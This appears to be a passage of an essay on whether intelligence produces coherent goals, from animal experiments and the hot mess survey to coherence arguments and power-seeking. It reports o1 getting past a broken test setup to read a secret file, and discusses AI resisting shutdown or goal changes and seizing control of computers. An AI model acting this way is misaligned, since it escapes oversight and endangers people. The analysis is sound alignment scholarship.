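- Predictability is how well an observer can say what a system will do. The worms that prefer three smells in a circle are predictable, but their preferences contradict each other.
- Coherence is freedom from such contradictions. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol was consistent with its aim of winning, but hardly anyone could have predicted it.
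- Flexible pursuit of outcomes is the ability to find another way when something blocks the first. People are better at this than any other animal, yet many of them make the contradictory choices in Allais's example.

More intelligent animals probably tend to be less predictable, because they have more options and more ways of choosing between them. They also pursue outcomes more flexibly, almost by definition, since that flexibility is much of what people mean by intelligence in animals. The main disagreement is about how coherence changes with intelligence.

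### The same choices for everyone

A fair test of whether intelligence makes choices more coherent has to give everyone the same options. In 2001 the economists William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry asked children and university students to choose between bundles of snacks and juice. About a quarter of the seven-year-olds passed GARP, a test of whether choices are consistent, compared with roughly 60% of the eleven-year-olds and the students. In 2014 Syngjoo Choi and colleagues reported that, among more than a thousand Dutch adults, those with more education made more consistent choices. Age and education are only rough substitutes for intelligence, but neither result suggests that more capable people are less coherent. Larger language models also gave fewer circular answers than smaller ones to the same questions.

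People may nevertheless look less consistent than simpler animals because they respond to things those animals ignore. The economist Amartya Sen describes a guest who would take an apple from a bowl of two but politely leaves the last one. Adding a second apple reverses her choice between an apple and nothing, much as decoys reversed the choices of frogs and slime moulds. A hungry crow would take an apple both times, so its choices would look consistent.

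A utility function can fit the guest's choices if "taking the last apple" counts as a separate outcome. We could test this explanation by seeing what she does when she is alone. If she takes the last apple then, her manners probably explain the reversal, and otherwise they probably don't.

People can also have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that she didn't. She may buy a packet in the morning and throw it away at lunch, which looks incoherent if we look only at her behavior. No experiment has shown a worm or a wasp in this kind of conflict. Some human inconsistency may therefore come from an ability that simpler animals lack.

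### How animals came to have goals

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett sorts creatures by how they find behaviour that works:

1. Darwinian creatures inherit fixed behaviour, and natural selection removes those whose behaviour fails.
2. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards.
3. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, test actions in an internal model first, so a bad idea can fail without killing them.
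4. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use thinking tools that they get from others, especially words.

One animal or program can fit several of these descriptions. A rat that has just learned to press a lever seems Popperian, but with practice it may become Skinnerian. AlphaGo's search is Popperian, while some of its training was Skinnerian.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello gives a more detailed history in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). In his account, an agent has a goal, perceives how far the situation is from it, acts, and checks the result. He doesn't count *C. elegans* as an agent because he thinks it only responds to stimuli. He then describes four stages, using living animals as stand-ins for extinct ancestors. The last column of the table gives an experimental result supporting each stage.

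| Stage | Stand-in | What is new | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed agents | Lizards | They vary their actions to reach a goal, and can hold back | Anole lizards found more than one way to uncover hidden food |
| Intentional agents | Squirrels and other mammals | They compare possible actions before choosing | When rats pause at a junction in a maze, brain cells that signal location represent the routes ahead |
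| Rational agents | Great apes | They understand causes and monitor their own thinking | If a shaken cup makes no sound, apes tend to look for food in the other cup |
| Socially normative agents | Humans | They form joint goals and hold each other to rules | Toddlers try to bring back a partner who stops cooperating, but chimpanzees in the same study did not |

Tomasello thinks unpredictable surroundings drove these changes, and that competition within social groups and, in humans, the need to cooperate added to the pressure. The evidence for each stage can be interpreted in other ways. For example, the rat's brain cells show that it represents places it might go, but not that it compares how good they are.

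Both sequences are about control, and neither implies that later creatures have fewer contradictory preferences. Tomasello's last stage may add a source of conflict. A person who has promised to help carry a table but would rather go home has both a joint goal and a goal of her own, and she may not weigh them consistently.

### Why have preferences at all?

An animal might manage its life with a set of drives and no preferences. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) that the pressures that produced beliefs need not have produced preferences. Predators hide and prey use camouflage, so an animal benefits from combining many clues into a picture of its surroundings. Signals from inside the body are more trustworthy because all of an animal's parts benefit if it survives. Thirst can therefore trigger drinking, and cold can trigger a search for warmth, without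 any state that compares water with warmth.

Another philosopher, David Spurrett, disagrees in *The Descent of Preferences* (2021). A reliable signal of thirst doesn't settle whether an animal should drink now or keep looking for food. The animal has one body with many possible uses, and Spurrett argues that representing the expected value of each available action can be an efficient way to choose among them.

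Suppose an animal has five needs, each at one of four levels. It can then be in 4⁵ = 1,024 internal states, and a complete list of rules would need an entry for each state in every situation. If the animal instead stored a value for each level of each need and added up the values, it would need only 20 numbers. It would need more numbers if the needs interacted, as when food is worth less to a thirsty animal. An animal with few needs and few actions would gain little from storing values this way.

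If Spurrett is right, something like a utility function should become more useful as animals become more versatile, which is the opposite of chaosmage's pattern. The neurons that track the value of juice in monkeys fit his view, while Leyhausen's account of separate urges in cats fits Sterelny's. But Spurrett's argument is only about the value of the actions available to an animal now, which is less than an overall utility function.

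### There is no single ladder

Living lizards are not our ancestors, and their lineage has been evolving for as long as ours since the two separated. Arranging worms, lizards, rats, apes and people in order makes each animal seem like an unfinished version of the next, and in 1969 the psychologists William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised their colleagues for comparing species this way. Tomasello uses modern lizards as stand-ins for early vertebrates, so he has to assume that the two are still alike in the relevant ways.

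Flexible behaviour also appears in distantly related animals. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues showed bumblebees how to get sugar water by moving a ball to a target. The demonstrator always moved the furthest ball, but the bees that had watched usually moved the nearest one, even when it was a different colour, so they had not simply copied the movement. Bees are insects, like digger wasps, so the generalisation that insects follow fixed routines is no safer than the generalisation that mammals plan.

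### The hot mess survey

A small survey by the AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) is the most direct attempt to test whether coherence falls with intelligence. He hypothesised that a more intelligent agent tends to be more of a "hot mess", with behaviour that undermines itself and follows no consistent goal.

Four people each made a list: one of AI models, one of non-human organisms, one of well-known people, and one of institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One person both made a list and ranked intelligence, so there were 14 participants, though Hägele and colleagues, who reprint the survey, count 15. All the participants had or were studying for doctorates, and all knew Sohl-Dickstein personally. He didn't tell them his hypothesis, and he shuffled the order of the entries for each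 person.

The entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a critical summary, describes this negative correlation as strong for living creatures and AI models and moderate for institutions. AI models ranked far lower for coherence than living creatures judged equally intelligent. Participants largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence.

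This disagreement is unsurprising given the question, which asked how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour matches a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that this wording combines at least two different ideas. An oak tree, for instance, doesn't undermine itself, but few people would say it pursues goals.

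### Does a wider range of behaviour explain the result?

More intelligent entities do more things, which gives observers more chances to notice a contradiction. Suppose two agents each have circular preferences in 1% of all groups of three options. An agent that chooses among 5 options has 10 such groups, of which 0.1 are circular on average. One that chooses among 20 options has 1,140 groups, of which about 11 are circular. Someone who judges coherence by the contradictions that come to mind will rate the second agent as much less coherent, although both contradict themselves at the same rate.

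In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a LessWrong discussion of the survey, one participant suggests that intelligent things seem inconsistent because they operate in a wider variety of environments. Another replies that ants live in far more environments than sloths, and that amoebas live wherever people do. This is evidence against explaining the inconsistency by habitat, but the second participant accepts that people behave in more varied ways than amoebas, and the calculation above requires only that difference in behavior.

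Comparing rates of contradiction avoids this problem. Circular preferences were rarer in the largest language models than in *C. elegans*, even though the models had far more options to compare. The comparison is rough, because crawling towards a smell is very different from answering "A" or "B". But it shows that having more options doesn't necessarily lead to a higher rate of contradiction.

In a comment on chaosmage's essay, UmamiSalami predicts that a person with options and sensory inputs as simple as a cat's would look like an equally simple maximiser. We could test this by asking new participants to rank a person, a cat and a worm for coherence, based only on how each chooses between two foods. If the person no longer ranked lowest, the range of behaviour would explain much of the original result.

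Participants may also have ranked entities by how simple they are to describe. Langosco, who trained the CoinRun agent, points out in the same discussion that a ball rolling downhill is easy to describe as minimising its potential energy. Someone else in the discussion imagines an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when it needs water, whereas a rat could learn to. The tree may still seem more coherent than the rat because a simpler model describes it. Sohl-Dickstein raises the related doubt that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand less of what crows do.

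Selection bias is another problem with the ranking of institutions. An institution may become well known because it is intelligent or because it pursues its aims consistently. One that does neither is unlikely to be listed, so the listed institutions that lack one quality will tend to have the other. This would produce a negative correlation on the list even if the two qualities were unrelated among institutions in general. Selection bias is less likely to explain the result for animals, since people can think of an animal such as a sea anemone whether or not it behaves consistently.

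Hägele and colleagues reverse the survey's coherence rankings and call the result "error-incoherence", which is also their name for the share of a model's error that comes from variance. But the survey's participants never saw repeated attempts at a task, so they could not have ranked that share. The two measures can also disagree. As *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out, a broken model that always gives the same answer is highly coherent if coherence means low variance, even though it pursues no goal.

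Even if coherence falls as intelligence rises, more intelligent entities may still pursue outcomes more effectively. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that effective capability is roughly an entity's total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An animal with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effective capability of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only half has an effective capability of 50.

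Sohl-Dickstein would like to replace opinions with measurements. For living things, he proposes measuring how much of a limited resource, such as time or food, goes to activities with no direct link to survival or reproduction. He acknowledges that play and courtship would be hard to classify. The measure also compares an animal's behaviour with its design objective rather than with its own goals. A neutered cat that spends the afternoon chasing a paper ball would count as incoherent, even if that is what it wants to do.

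## Should general AI be expected to have goals?

People in Sohl-Dickstein's survey ranked more intelligent entities as less coherent. The best-known argument that general AI will have goals is that AI should show the opposite trend, contradicting itself less as it becomes more capable, until it behaves like an expected utility maximiser. Two other arguments don't depend on coherence. One is that people will build goal-directed AI because it is useful, and the other is that no system can finish a long task without something like wanting the result.

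### The coherence argument

1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that is certain to lose it something it values.
2. Highly capable AI systems won't accept such trades.
3. So highly capable AI systems will maximise expected utility.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), Yudkowsky accepts that a machine might go in circles because avoiding them is too hard to compute. But he thinks people wouldn't be able to see those circles either, so to them the machine may as well have consistent preferences. Similarly, a beginner watching two grandmasters can't spot their mistakes and does best to assume they make none.

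The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem establishes the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about agents whose preferences meet four conditions, and it doesn't involve losses. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Money-pump arguments do exist, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson examines a set of them in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). They are about agents that know in advance which choices they will face. Thornley mainly criticizes the argument for completeness. Suppose an agent can't compare a Fabergé egg with its lost wedding album. Someone offers to swap its egg for the album, and then the album for the same egg with a scratch. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it might accept both and end up with a scratched egg when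 it could have kept a perfect one.

The agent can avoid this by never taking anything worse than what it has already turned down. It then refuses the scratched egg and keeps the album. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it didn't prefer the scratched egg to the album. Gustafsson's argument rules this out by assuming that a rational choice should depend only on the options still ahead. Thornley replies that even if this is true of rationality, it doesn't follow that a machine will ignore what it has given up.

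Shah agrees about the completeness problem but thinks Thornley overstates his case. Thornley accepts that an agent must behave like an expected utility maximiser if its preferences are complete and it avoids such losses. Shah and Thornley's disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about whether capable AI will have complete preferences. Some of Thornley's critics can't imagine a powerful and useful system without them. Others find it easy to imagine, because comparing everything with everything else takes a lot of computing. A system that saved time by filling the gaps in its ranking at random might create circular preferences, which would leave it worse off than the gaps did.

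Bales has more doubts about the second premise. An AI with circular preferences among three rare minerals loses nothing unless someone knows its preferences, has the minerals and wants to exploit it. Someone who wants to exploit the AI can also lie to it or threaten it, which works on expected utility maximisers too. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that developers could use to improve the system in other ways, such as its understanding of financial markets. Company boards are under heavy competitive pressure, yet they decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent.

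Bales still thinks coherence is relevant. He expects development to push AI systems towards avoiding such losses, especially in situations they often meet and where mistakes have serious consequences. This prediction is more believable, but it covers only some of a system's choices. It also leaves open what the system cares about, since even the twitching robot maximises some utility function.

### Pressure instead of proof

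Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on coherence, accepts that maximising expected utility is logically compatible with any behaviour. She thinks this matters less than what coherence makes likely:

1. Some AI systems will have preferences that conflict with each other.
2. Such conflicts waste things that the system, its makers or its users value, so someone has a reason to remove them.
3. Removing a conflict usually leaves a system that wants roughly the same things as before but pursues them with less waste.
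4. So AI systems that already have something like goals will tend to become more goal-directed.

In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for what was available at $5. If the program's only goals are a good membership and more money for its user, and it weighs the two differently each time, it has failed by its own standards, even though an observer could invent a utility function that favours this sequence. The likely repair is for the program to weigh the two consistently, rather than to start valuing discounts for their own sake.

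According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), this pressure leads a system to correct itself only if it detects the conflict, stands to lose enough for it to matter, objects to the loss, and can change its own preferences. Its makers can correct it instead if they notice the problem. The page accepts that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. Grace points out that people still make the contradictory choices in Allais's example, even after hundreds of thousands of years of such pressure.

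Shah replies that the argument starts from a system that already cares about something. It may explain how weak goals become strong ones, but it doesn't explain why an intelligent system would have weak goals in the first place. A very capable expert system might answer medical questions without caring about anything. Grace agrees that the pressure probably doesn't affect a system with no goals at all.

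Ngo objects that nobody knows what it means for a real system to have consistent internal preferences. He compares utilities to the health points of characters in computer games. A character dies when its points run out, and one could prove theorems about why more points are better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would get nowhere, because the concept doesn't apply to cells and tissues. One of his readers replied that a proof of how to use health points would still be very useful for deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agrees, but thinks predicting an AI's goals is more like designing the liver.

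His objection is less damaging when the pressure comes from a system's developers. A developer who notices that the assistant overpays for gyms can retrain it without knowing whether anything inside it counts as a preference. But then the developer's goals determine what counts as wasteful, and the system becomes consistent about the tasks people give it. Whether it also gets its own goals depends on what system people want to build.

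### People will want AI that pursues goals

1. People have goals, and they build AI to help achieve them.
2. A system that finds its own means to a goal can do things that its users wouldn't have thought of.
3. So people will build systems that pursue goals.

Shah sets out this argument and finds it fairly convincing. AlphaGo's move 37 illustrates the second premise, since an instruction to play like an expert would not have produced it. Ngo adds that such flexibility is more valuable for broader tasks. The makers of a general assistant can't train it in advance for everything its users will ask.

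But the argument shows only that a person and an AI will pursue a goal together. Shah imagines someone who decides each morning what the AI should do, and an AI that plans only for that day. Together they could finish a project that takes years, although the AI never has a goal that lasts longer than a day. He doesn't claim that this would be safe, because a very capable system could do a lot of damage in a day. The arrangement would also be hard to maintain. If the AI understands the project much better than its user, the morning decision becomes the weakest part of the process, and a company that lets the AI decide will get more done.

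Shah also suggests that an AI could learn to behave as a person would. Wei Dai replies that a person who wants something will find new ways to get it when circumstances change. To predict what she would do in a new situation, the AI may have to reason towards her goals as she does, and it would then be about as goal-directed as she is.

Shah partly accepts this, but he distinguishes two assistants, both working on goal X. One works on X because its user wants X, and switches to Y when the user does. The other wants X itself. They behave identically until the user changes their mind. Only the second then has a reason to carry on with X, or to stop the user from changing its goal. People who want a useful assistant therefore have a reason to build the first kind and a strong reason to avoid the second.

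The way engineers train AI systems also affects how far ahead the systems' goals are likely to extend. Reinforcement learning usually happens in episodes, such as a single game, so it directly rewards only what happens within an episode. Training an AI as a chief executive this way would take far too long, because it would have to work through many complete careers. Engineers are more likely to train it on shorter tasks and hope its abilities carry over to longer ones. Ngo expects them to aim for this deliberately, and he thinks an AI's goals could carry over too. Similarly, some people plan centuries ahead, although evolution never selected anyone for results that distant.

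### The long-task argument

In the *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares argues that an AI that can finish long, difficult projects will also behave as if it wants things:

1. Long tasks in the real world meet obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To finish such a task reliably, a system has to keep finding new ways to the same result.
3. A system that keeps steering towards a result despite obstacles wants that result in the behaviourist sense.
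4. So an AI that can reliably finish long tasks wants things in this sense.

Soares makes no claim about feelings. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself back in. Yudkowsky and Soares develop the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One of their examples is a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to read a secret file from another program. That program had failed to start because of a mistake in the test, so o1 found a way into the system running the test, started a new copy and had it print the secret.

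AI systems can now complete much longer tasks than they could when Soares wrote his essay. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

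A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figure for GPT-5 may be slightly too high. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, because too few of its current tasks are long enough. Most of the tasks involve software and have a clear test of success, unlike much human work. The argument also requires a system to overcome obstacles reliably, and a system that fails half the time doesn't do that.

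Some evidence supports the second premise. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports that scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. The result is preliminary, and better models tend to do better on most tests, so it doesn't show that adaptability makes the repairs succeed.

Some critics accept that long tasks need persistence but doubt that the AI has to supply it. A person or a simple program could repeatedly ask a language model for the next step towards a goal and then carry it out. The model would do all the difficult thinking without wanting anything. Defenders reply that the model and program together still steer towards a result, and that it is the combination that acts in the world. They are right, but the critics' point affects what kind of goal to expect. If the goal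 is a line in the program's instructions, the user can change it by editing that line.

### What happens when the task is over?

An AI can want the result of a task without wanting anything after it. If it has to repair a website by five o'clock on Friday and cares only about whether the site works then, it has no reason to resist being switched off that evening. The same is true of a chess robot that cares only about the current game, once that game is over. o1 completed its task by reading the secret, and nothing it did to get the secret required any interest in what happened next.

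In practice, such a goal can persist in at least three ways. First, some tasks have no end, such as keeping a website running or making a company grow. A system pursuing one behaves much like a system with a lasting goal, even if the goal came from its user.

A task with an end can also last too long if the AI is never certain that it has finished. Suppose an AI with no deadline thinks there is a 1% chance that its repair has failed, and each hour of checking halves that chance. If the AI cares only about maximizing the chance of success, it will keep checking forever. If it also treats each hour of checking as being as bad as a 0.1 percentage point increase in the chance of failure, it will check for three hours, which reduce the chance by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 percentage points. It will then stop, because a fourth hour would reduce the chance by only about 0.06 percentage points.

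Third, the AI may never have wanted the result of the task itself. Soares thinks training is unlikely to produce exactly the goal programmers intend. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but they ended up wanting food, warmth and admiration, and they invented birth control. An AI that learns from thousands of tasks might similarly come to want something that helped with most of them, such as computing power or approval. Finishing one task would not satisfy that desire, and Soares fears the AI would treat people who tried to switch it off as another obstacle.

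Soares's conclusion depends most on this last step, but he admits that he offers even less argument for it than for the rest. The CoinRun agent shows that training can produce the wrong target, but its target still lay within the level it was playing, so the example doesn't show that training can produce a want that connects one task to the next. A reviewer of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* adds that even a lasting want need not be dangerous, because an AI could also want to act with integrity, and that want could outweigh its desire to finish the job.

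### General AI without goals of its own

Ngo argues that an AI won't become goal-directed just by becoming intelligent. Planning, choosing by outcomes and adapting to change are separate abilities, which a system will develop only if its training selects for them. The human visual system does very difficult processing without having goals. A language model might similarly learn to answer questions that no human can answer, without having any goals for how people use the answers. People may find this hard to imagine because their ancestors needed to understand the world to act in it.

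Ngo also gives the main reason to doubt that this will happen. It may be hard to train an AI for advanced intellectual work without letting it act, meet obstacles and try again, and such training selects for the abilities he lists. Developers now reward language models for completing long tasks with tools, so they are already selecting for some of those abilities. Ngo's argument is therefore less of a reason to expect AI without goals, but it is still a reason to look at what the training rewarded. Training on separate tasks favours persistence within each task, and it favours a goal that extends beyond the task only if having that goal helps the AI complete the task.

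In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed another way to have very capable AI without a single general agent. His "comprehensive AI services" are a large collection of systems that each provide a particular service. One might design a circuit, another test it and a third look for security flaws, while others develop new services. Together they could do everything a general agent could, but each would have a limited job, budget and deadline, and none would need goals for the world as a whole.

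One problem with Drexler's proposal is that someone has to combine the services. Running a company means deciding what to do when the designers, lawyers and accountants disagree, and an AI that did this well would look much like the general agent Drexler hopes to avoid. Ngo points out that a group of systems can be goal-directed even when none of its members is, particularly if they trained together to cooperate. If they competed during training, they may instead interfere with each other. AI has also developed somewhat differently from what Drexler described, since a single language model now does many jobs that he might have given to separate services. But people still mostly use these models for one bounded task at a time, and in his proposal it is the bounded tasks that limit goals.

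More recently, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). Its world model would generate theories to account for data, and a second component would use those theories to answer questions. Both would represent their uncertainty. Scientists could use the system for research, and it could also serve as a safeguard on other AI systems. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance were low enough.

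An obvious objection to Bengio's proposal is that anyone could turn such a system into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carrying it out, reporting the result and asking again. Many people would have a commercial reason to do this. Answering hard questions may also require some planning, as when a scientist decides which calculations and experiments are worth doing. Richens and colleagues proved that agents that are good at pursuing many goals need a world model, but Bengio's proposal requires that a system can have a world model without pursuing goals, which seems possible in principle. Whether most general AI will be built this way depends on developers' choices, and the usefulness argument gives them a reason to add goals.

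### Arguing from cats and AlphaGo

Cats and AlphaGo are both good at reaching outcomes, and there is no good evidence that either has an overall goal. Inferring from this that general AI won't have one either requires assuming that cats and AlphaGo really lack overall goals, and that they lack them for a reason that also applies to general AI.

The first assumption, that cats and AlphaGo lack overall goals, is uncertain because nobody has measured a cat's trade-offs and we can't tell from AlphaGo's play what its goal implies outside the game. The second assumption, that a general AI would be like them, is weaker. AlphaGo has no preferences about tomorrow's weather because it can't represent the weather or affect it, and a cat may have no plans for next year because it can't think that far ahead. A general AI could do these things, so those limits would not apply to it.

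The cases do support the weaker conclusion that competence alone is not enough evidence of an overall goal, since a system can become extremely good at something without acquiring one. A rat's action can also change from goal-directed to habitual while looking the same from outside. If a general AI completes a task well, we still have to find out how it would respond if the value of the result changed.

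The opposite inference is that general AI will have goals because people, who are general agents, have them. Shah points out that this is a sample of one. Other intelligent animals, such as octopuses, make the sample a little larger, but they all evolved, and engineers build AI differently. Generality also doesn't seem to be what gave people goals. Rats, which are far less general than people, press levers for food they value, so animals probably had goals long before any of them had human intelligence. A language model that learned to predict text was not selected for staying alive and reproducing, as the ancestors of these animals were.

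The comparison with people is more useful when an AI's training resembles the conditions in which humans evolved. If engineers reward an AI for achieving results in varied and unpredictable surroundings, it faces some of the same demands as our ancestors did, and it may develop similar ways of meeting them. Language models also learn from text written by people, so they may copy some of those people's goals or the habit of having goals. But even if the analogy were perfect, we wouldn't expect an AI to have an overall utility function. People have careers, friendships and promises that last for decades, and they often can't say how much of one they would give up for another.

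### Which goals would make AI dangerous?

The arguments above support three different conclusions, which people often run together when they say that AI "will have goals".

| | Task goal | Lasting goal | Overall utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Repair this website | Keep gaining influence, whatever the current task | One ranking of all world states |
| When it ends | When the task does | It carries over from task to task | Never, though it may rank an early shutdown highly |
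| Main argument for expecting it | Usefulness and long tasks | Goals that training produces by accident, or tasks without an end | Coherence |
| Main doubt | Persistence may come from the user's instructions | Training may reward nothing beyond the task | Gaps in a ranking need not cause losses |

Arguments about the risks of advanced AI usually rely on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, which is the idea that power, money and survival are useful for almost any goal. Omohundro's chess robot is an early example. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

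- Power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore seek power.
- They would seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So the fact that something would help an agent achieve its goals doesn't show that the agent would pursue it. It is another large step to conclude that an AI would pursue it even if doing so seriously harmed people. The AI would have to care very little about what happens to people, or care enough about something else to outweigh the harm.

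A version of the chess robot shows how the second of these could happen. Suppose the robot gets 1 unit of utility for each win and loses a million for disempowering humanity. It would win 10,000 games by ordinary means, but could win 10 million if it controlled the world's computers. The extra wins are worth about 10 million, so it takes control. If wins after the first 100,000 counted for nothing, the robot would still have an overall utility function, but it could gain at most 90,000 by taking control, so it would leave humanity alone.

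An overall utility function is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to make an AI dangerous. An AI with several lasting goals that it can't fully compare might still seek power, because power helps with all of them. The arguments depend on the AI having a goal large enough in scope to make great power worth having, and too little concern for anything that would restrain it. Ngo similarly limits the worry to agents with large-scale goals that pursue power even when this leads to extreme outcomes. An AI whose goal was to remain under human control could be highly goal-directed yet never try to gain influence.

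A task goal can meet this standard if the task is large enough. Thorstad takes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put a similar case to GPT-4o, which refused to infect anyone and explained why. He concludes that systems that learn from human text are much less likely to misunderstand instructions so badly. This is a good reply to the idea that an AI would follow such an instruction because it didn't know better. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would do, because a system can know what people want without being motivated by it, and what language models say about outcomes has so far been a poor guide to how hard they work to achieve them.

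Thorstad is also right that the clearest examples of misplaced goals come from simple systems, such as the agent that collected too many keys. A more relevant test would be to give a capable agent a long task and observe what it does with leftover money, computing power and access after finishing. An agent with only a task goal has no reason to keep them, whereas one with a lasting goal does, unless it also cares about giving them back or expects someone to check.
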